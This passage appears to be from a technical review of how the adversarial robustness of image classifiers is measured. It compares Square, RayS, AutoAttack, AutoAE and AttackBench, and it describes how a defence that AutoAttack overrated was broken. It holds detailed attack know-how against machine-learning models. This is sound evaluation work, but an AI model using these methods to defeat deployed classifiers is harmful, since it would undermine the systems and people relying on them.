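This is a reasonable way to choose an attack for an undefended model. It doesn't support a claim about other attacks on a model whose scores have been deliberately distorted, because the distortion can change how attacks rank. Under the defence by Chen and colleagues, SignHunter overtook Square on CIFAR-10, and on an ImageNet WideResNet-50, accuracy was 56.80% under SignHunter and 62.51% under Square. The modified versions of Square improve on a single run of the ordinary attack, but they all propose the same squares and use the same distorted scores.

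The dashed-line defence keeps every label, so it can't affect decision-based attacks, which use only labels. According to the paper, it "neither helps nor harms" in that setting. An accuracy of 72.3% under Square is therefore no evidence about robustness to RayS or HopSkipJump, which are both decision-based.

### When noise reaches the labels too

Other defences add random noise to the raw scores, and Square can be the better test of these defences. Hong and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and computed the label from the noisy scores. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.1, with up to 1,000 queries on ImageNet and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

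| Model | Square | RayS | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-18, no noise | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, noisy scores | 0.8 | 43.9 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, noisy scores | 0.0 | 46.8 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNeXt-29, noisy scores | 0.4 | 52.5 | 28.1 |

Testing the noisy ImageNet model with RayS alone would have made it look fairly robust, but Square fooled it on nearly every image. Hong and colleagues suggest that scores carry richer and smoother information than labels, so noise hides less of it.

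The location of an attack's queries probably matters too. Decision-based attacks make many of their queries close to the boundary, where the top two classes have almost equal scores and noise of this size often reverses their order, which can ruin a binary search. When the top class leads by 1, the noise reverses the order in only about one in 5,000 queries. If the developer instead computed the label before adding the noise, the noise would not affect decision-based attacks.

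The large ε also favours Square. A limit of 0.1 is more than six times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and Square needed only 18 queries on average against the noisy model, so the noise had little chance to disrupt its search. Which attack does better can vary even for one kind of noise. When the noise was on the inputs, Square also beat RayS in this study, but Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse.

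Finally, a defense that detects repeated queries could stop Square and still miss a transfer attack that sends a single image. Blacklight, one such defense, flagged every Square run in these tests after about two queries.

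## Can a fixed suite of attacks vouch for attacks it does not contain?

Nobody can run every attack on a model, so evaluators run a few and use the results to judge its robustness to the rest. AutoAttack always runs the same four attacks with the same settings. This makes results comparable between papers, but a defence can score well just because it disrupts those four attacks.

### What the fixed settings achieved

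In 2020, developers of defences mostly chose their own attacks and settings, so their figures were hard to compare. For four CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, the table shows the robust accuracy that the original papers reported and the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured with AutoAttack.

| Model | Original figure | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 26.93 |
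| Carmon | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| Madry | 47.04 | 44.04 |

The first two models had the highest originally reported robustness in Croce and Hein's main comparison at this limit, about 20 points above Madry's older model. Under AutoAttack, both score well below Madry's.

AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy by more than ten points for 13 deterministic models and in seven of nine tests of randomised ones. The largest drop in the main comparison, from 64.25% to zero, was on an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues. Only one deterministic model, by Qin and colleagues, had a reported accuracy lower than the one AutoAttack found, by 0.03 points. Its original evaluation used 180 restarts of a PGD variant with 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

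On its own, Square gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 17 of the 49 models, nine of them on MNIST. Among the gradient attacks, the targeted DLR attack did so for 45 models, FAB for 39 and the cross-entropy attack for 21. An evaluator who ran only Square would have missed most of the overestimates that the full suite exposed.

The record shows that AutoAttack was better than the tests developers were running in 2020, but not how close its figures are to the true robust accuracy. Those figures may become less reliable once developers use the suite to choose between designs. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true robust accuracy of 40%, and AutoAttack overestimates each by between 0 and 5 points. By choosing the version with the best score, the developer would choose the one AutoAttack overestimates most, even without intending to deceive anyone.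 To guard against defences that adapt to AutoAttack, Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to attack the models on RobustBench.

### Which models RobustBench admits

RobustBench also limits which models may enter. A model's gradients must generally be nonzero, it must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not run an optimization loop while it classifies.

Models that round pixel values to a few levels often have zero gradients, because their output is flat between levels. Zero gradients give gradient attacks no direction to follow, and Croce and colleagues consider attacks that use only the model's outputs a weaker substitute. They knew of no competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone, so excluding such models loses little of value. Random outputs make gradient estimates noisy for both white-box and black-box attacks. They also make robust accuracy ambiguous,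 since a model may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If a model runs an optimization loop to make its prediction, an attacker has to compute the gradient through every step of the loop, which is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation.

Attacks designed for a particular defence can often overcome these features. But Croce and colleagues knew of no standard test that worked well across all defences with them, and they preferred a reliable leaderboard to one that accepts every model. They say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears.

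The rules make it safer to draw conclusions about other attacks, because they exclude many of the models whose accuracy varies most between attacks. They exclude the random ensemble that kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18% under a transfer attack, because it is random, and the score-altering defence by Chen and colleagues, because it runs 100 optimization steps per image.

Some models that mask their gradients still appear to meet all three conditions, including the single classifier with a small front end by Boytsov and colleagues. AutoAttack's reliability flag, which compares Square with the gradient attacks, should help there because Square did far better. On the random ensemble, Square added almost nothing, so the flag would have missed the problem, but the rule against randomness covers that case.

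When the flag indicates a possible problem, Croce and colleagues run further attacks. On the discontinuous model by Xiao and colleagues, they gave Square 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A separate column on the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy found by AutoAttack or any other evaluation, which is a better guide to a model's robustness than the AutoAttack figure alone.

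### Other norms, larger changes and other datasets

Each leaderboard result applies to one norm, one ε and one dataset. RobustBench tests models under the norm they were trained for, so a good result is weak evidence of robustness to attacks under another norm.

Suppose an attacker turns a single black pixel white in a CIFAR-10 image. All three of the pixel's color values change by the full range, so the l-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255, and the l2 distance is √3 (about 1.73), more than three times the limit of 0.5. Neither CIFAR-10 leaderboard covers this image, although most people would hardly notice the change.

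Even perfect robustness under the l-infinity norm would cover only a small part of the usual l2 threat model. An l2 change of size r may alter only one input value, so a guarantee for l-infinity changes up to 8/255 covers all l2 changes only up to the same size, about 0.031. The usual l2 limit is 16 times as large.

Croce and Hein's results show that changing the norm can change which training method does better. On CIFAR-10, the model by Rice and colleagues had higher robust accuracy than the one by Engstrom and colleagues under the l-infinity norm (53.42% versus 49.25%), but lower under the l2 norm (67.68% versus 69.24%). Both groups had trained a separate model for each norm. A model attacked under a norm it was not trained for would probably do worse.

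The best attack can also change with the norm, and Cinà and colleagues rank attacks separately for each one. One of the strongest in their benchmark is σ-zero, which tries to change as few input values as possible. Some alterations, such as small rotations or shifts in colour, don't fit any of these norms well. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes under such norms as necessary but not sufficient.

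The choice of ε also matters, and Square can greatly understate its effect. JEM-0, the model by Grathwohl and colleagues that the combined attacks almost completely broke at ε = 8/255, is 92.82% accurate without an attack. At ε = 4/255, its accuracy was 89.52% under Square and 42.55% under the combined attacks. Someone who ran only Square might have thought that changes of 4/255 hardly affected the model, but the combined attacks fooled it on about half the test images with changes of that size.

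Two of the training methods that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 also have models for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: no attack, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: no attack, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | 87.11, 54.92 | 59.23, 28.42 |
| Rice | 85.34, 53.42 | 53.83, 18.95 |

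Under AutoAttack, the two methods are 1.5 points apart on CIFAR-10 and 9.5 points apart on CIFAR-100. No one could have predicted the larger gap from the CIFAR-10 result alone.

### Is the usual test realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) make a more general criticism in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so heavily that a simple detector could reject nearly all of them, and that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones.

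Lorenz and colleagues' detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into patterns of different fineness, and uses the strength of each pattern to detect whether someone has altered the image. One version examines only the image, while the other also examines the feature maps, the intermediate values that the network computes from the image. They tested six attacks on networks without adversarial training and counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the image and the detector missed the change. The table gives these success rates as percentages of all test images, first for the image-only version and then for the one that also uses feature maps. DeepFool, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for the smallest change that fools the model.

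| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.00, 0.33 | 11.00, 0.33 | 4.33, 0.00 |
| DeepFool | 53.33, 47.00 | 53.00, 52.00 | 48.33, 52.67 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.67, 40.67 | 48.33, 51.33 | 46.00, 58.33 |

All three attacks fooled the undefended networks on every image, so the differences in their results come from the detector. It caught almost all of AutoAttack's images but did little better than guessing on the other two attacks. An undefended network paired with this detector would therefore resist AutoAttack almost completely but fail against Carlini-Wagner on around half the images. AutoAttack was easier to detect on larger images, while the other two stayed about as hard.

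The success rates don't count false alarms, but Lorenz and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms in one number. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, as the scores suggest, the image-only detector wrongly flagged about a third of the unaltered ImageNet pictures at 32 by 32 pixels, a rate few services could accept. The feature-map version did much better on AutoAttack's ImageNet examples, with rates below 1% for both missed attacks and false alarms.

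The experiments also favour attacks that make small changes. An undefended network misclassifies images after a tiny change, so DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can stop long before they reach 8/255, while AutoAttack's l-infinity attacks may use the full limit. Lorenz and colleagues report that AutoAttack remained easier to detect at smaller limits too. But the experiments didn't include an adversarially trained model, which would force all the attacks to make larger changes. They also didn't include attacks designed to evade the detector, which an attacker who knew about it would use.

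Lorenz and colleagues go further and suggest that AutoAttack changes images beyond reasonable class boundaries. Croce and colleagues take the opposite view, since they use limits from the literature that are meant to leave the true class unchanged. The detection results don't settle this, because a detector can find a faint statistical pattern in a photograph that a person would still call a frog.

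The criticism does show that AutoAttack tests a classifier rather than a complete system. If a service uses a detector, an evaluator has to attack the classifier and detector together.

### A defence that AutoAttack overrated

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined recent defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence. They still broke many of these defences with new adaptive attacks. If developers who study their own defence can miss its weakness, a suite with fixed settings can miss it too.

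This happened with a defence that *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed. It gives a network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise and small random shifts, then combines the classifications that different layers of the network suggest. Without adversarial training, the defence reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, level with the top three CIFAR-10 models and ahead of the best CIFAR-100 model. Attacks on it also produced image changes that people could interpret, a property often found in robust models.

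Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it at ε = 8/255. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack is below 72% because the paper that introduced the defence used larger models and longer training. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
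|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a simplified copy | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a similar APGD attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

With only 100 images, the sampling error on a figure near 60% is about five points, far too small to explain a 51-point drop. The results don't cover Fort and Lakshminarayanan's adversarially trained versions, which had reached about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

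AutoAttack missed most of the adversarial examples partly because of CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' scores. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then, in the published code, uses the third-highest score for each class. The layer that supplies this score may change as the attacker alters the image, so a gradient that helps at one step may not help at the next. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average in their copy of the model, computed adversarial images on that copy, and then tried them on the real defence.

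The other reason was that the loss changed randomly from one run to the next, which gave it a jagged surface with many false low points. Averaging the gradient over up to 100 random runs smoothed out much of this. Even plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps averaged out some of the noise.

The defence uses random noise, so RobustBench's rules would have kept it off the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that would have revealed the problem without a new attack. They replaced the network's last layer so that every test image had a known adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation on the altered network. A sound evaluation should find an adversarial example for every image, but this one found them for only 60%.

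Adaptive attacks can contain errors too. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured each change from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. After Fort found the error, Zhang and colleagues corrected the paper. For the new version, they saved the adversarial images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original defence and images.

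### Would a larger or automatically built suite help?

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, a method that chooses the attacks in a suite automatically. AutoAE starts with an empty suite and repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most new images per step of computation. Suppose attack A breaks 40 images in 50 steps and attack B breaks 50 images in 100 steps. AutoAE adds A first, because A breaks 0.8 images per step and B breaks 0.5. If B would then break 20 of the images that A missed in 100 steps, and attack C would break 12 of them in 30 steps, AutoAE adds C next, because C breaks 0.4 new images per step and B breaks 0.2.

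Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting suite reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best success rate that any combination of the candidate attacks could achieve with the same number of steps. The guarantee applies to the model and images used to build the suite. It doesn't cover other models or attacks outside the candidate set. The candidates all followed gradients, so they didn't include Square.

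Liu and colleagues used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to build one suite for each norm, then ran the suites on 45 models from RobustBench. The improvement over AutoAttack was usually tiny, with a median difference in robust accuracy of 0.04 points and a difference of 0.1 points or less for 36 of the 45 models. The largest difference was on the l2 model by Rice and colleagues, where AutoAE left 64.40% accuracy and AutoAttack left 67.68%. The next largest was on an ImageNet model by Wong and colleagues, where AutoAE left 24.80% and AutoAttack left 26.24%.

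For these models, AutoAttack had already broken nearly every image that the new combination of gradient attacks could break. This is good evidence that AutoAttack uses gradients well on adversarially trained models, but weaker evidence that the remaining images are robust, since both suites depend on gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples.

Liu and colleagues also built a suite specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model, and report that it reduced the model's accuracy to 46.3%, from 66.53% under their general suite. A 20-point drop on a leading model would be very important if confirmed. It is also surprising, because the special suite used only 664 steps and the same kinds of attack as before, while AutoAttack's gradient attacks use 1,900 steps and left accuracy at 66.58%. The error in the first evaluation by Zhang and colleagues shows why such a surprising result needs independent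 confirmation, including a separate check of the altered images.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, give the formula behind the benchmark scores mentioned earlier. For each image, they take the smallest successful change that any of their 102 attack implementations found, and compare each attack with this combined result:

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the size of change at which the best combined result reduces accuracy to zero. A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε, up to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined result. For example, if ρ is 90% and ε₀ is 10 steps out of 255, then ρε₀ is 900. If A* is 300 and A is 420, the attack scores (900 − 420)/(900 − 300), or 0.8.

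AttackBench's score compares individual attacks across many values of ε, so you can't subtract it from AutoAttack's robust accuracy to get the robust accuracy under a larger suite. AttackBench is more useful for choosing attacks and checking their code. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in existing implementations, and some attacks could not finish their runs.

AttackBench shares a limitation with AutoAE because all 102 of its implementations follow gradients. On a model with masked gradients, they may all miss the same adversarial examples. The combined result would then be far from the true optimum, and an attack could score close to 1 while breaking few images. Adding more attacks helps only if some of them do not depend on the feature that the defence disrupts.

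### Which tests would support a claim of black-box robustness?

To support a claim about attacks outside the suite, an evaluator needs attacks that rely on different information and search in different ways. The evaluator should run Square on its own on every test image that the model classifies correctly, and report accuracy at several points, for example after 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 queries. If Square leaves lower accuracy than strong gradient attacks, the model probably masks its gradients. If accuracy is still falling at the last query, the search ended too early and the final figure overstates robustness. If accuracy hardly falls on a model that gradient attacks break easily, something is probably blocking Square, such as noise or altered scores.

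A gradient-estimating attack such as NES can show that Square failed because the model's scores were noisy. It can also expose a model that has learned to ignore square patches but is still sensitive to finer patterns. NES usually needs many queries, so its failure after 1,000 is weak evidence of robustness. It is also a poor check for masked gradients, because they interfere with it too.

A decision-based attack such as RayS reveals a defence that changes the scores but not the labels. RayS uses less information than Square, so if it breaks more images, the scores are probably unreliable. RayS shouldn't replace the other tests, because Croce and colleagues found that a leaderboard based on it tended to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the defence developers' own evaluations.

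Transfer attacks reveal adversarial examples that a search through queries can't find. They also show whether a model's protection depends on limiting queries or detecting repeated ones. The surrogate model used to create the attacks should be as similar to the target as an attacker could realistically obtain. If the defence adds a component to a public model, the evaluator should try that public model as the surrogate first. Otherwise, a model with the same architecture and training method is a good choice.

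Results from Liu and colleagues show how much the choice of source model matters. They used AutoAttack to compute adversarial images on one adversarially trained model, the source, and tested them on another. The model by Carmon and colleagues kept 83.58% accuracy on images computed on a model by Ding and colleagues, but only 76.13% on images computed on one by Cui and colleagues. Its accuracy was 59.53% when AutoAttack attacked it directly.

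For a model with random outputs, the evaluator should repeat the query attacks, averaging five, ten or more outputs for each queried image and increasing the query budget to match. If accuracy falls as more outputs are averaged, the noise was preventing the ordinary attack from finding adversarial examples. The evaluator should also run the model several times on each final image, and decide in advance how often the model must misclassify an image for it to count as successfully attacked.

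Finally, an adaptive attack can reveal a weakness specific to the defence, as it did with CrossMax. The evaluator replaces the part of the defence most likely to mislead an attack with something simpler, attacks the simplified model, and tries the resulting images on the complete one. This usually requires the weights, so the success rate may be higher than an outsider could achieve. A successful attack still shows that adversarial examples exist, and an outsider with more queries or a better surrogate may find them. If the adaptive attack fails, a test on a network with known adversarial examples, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran, can show whether the attack is too weak.
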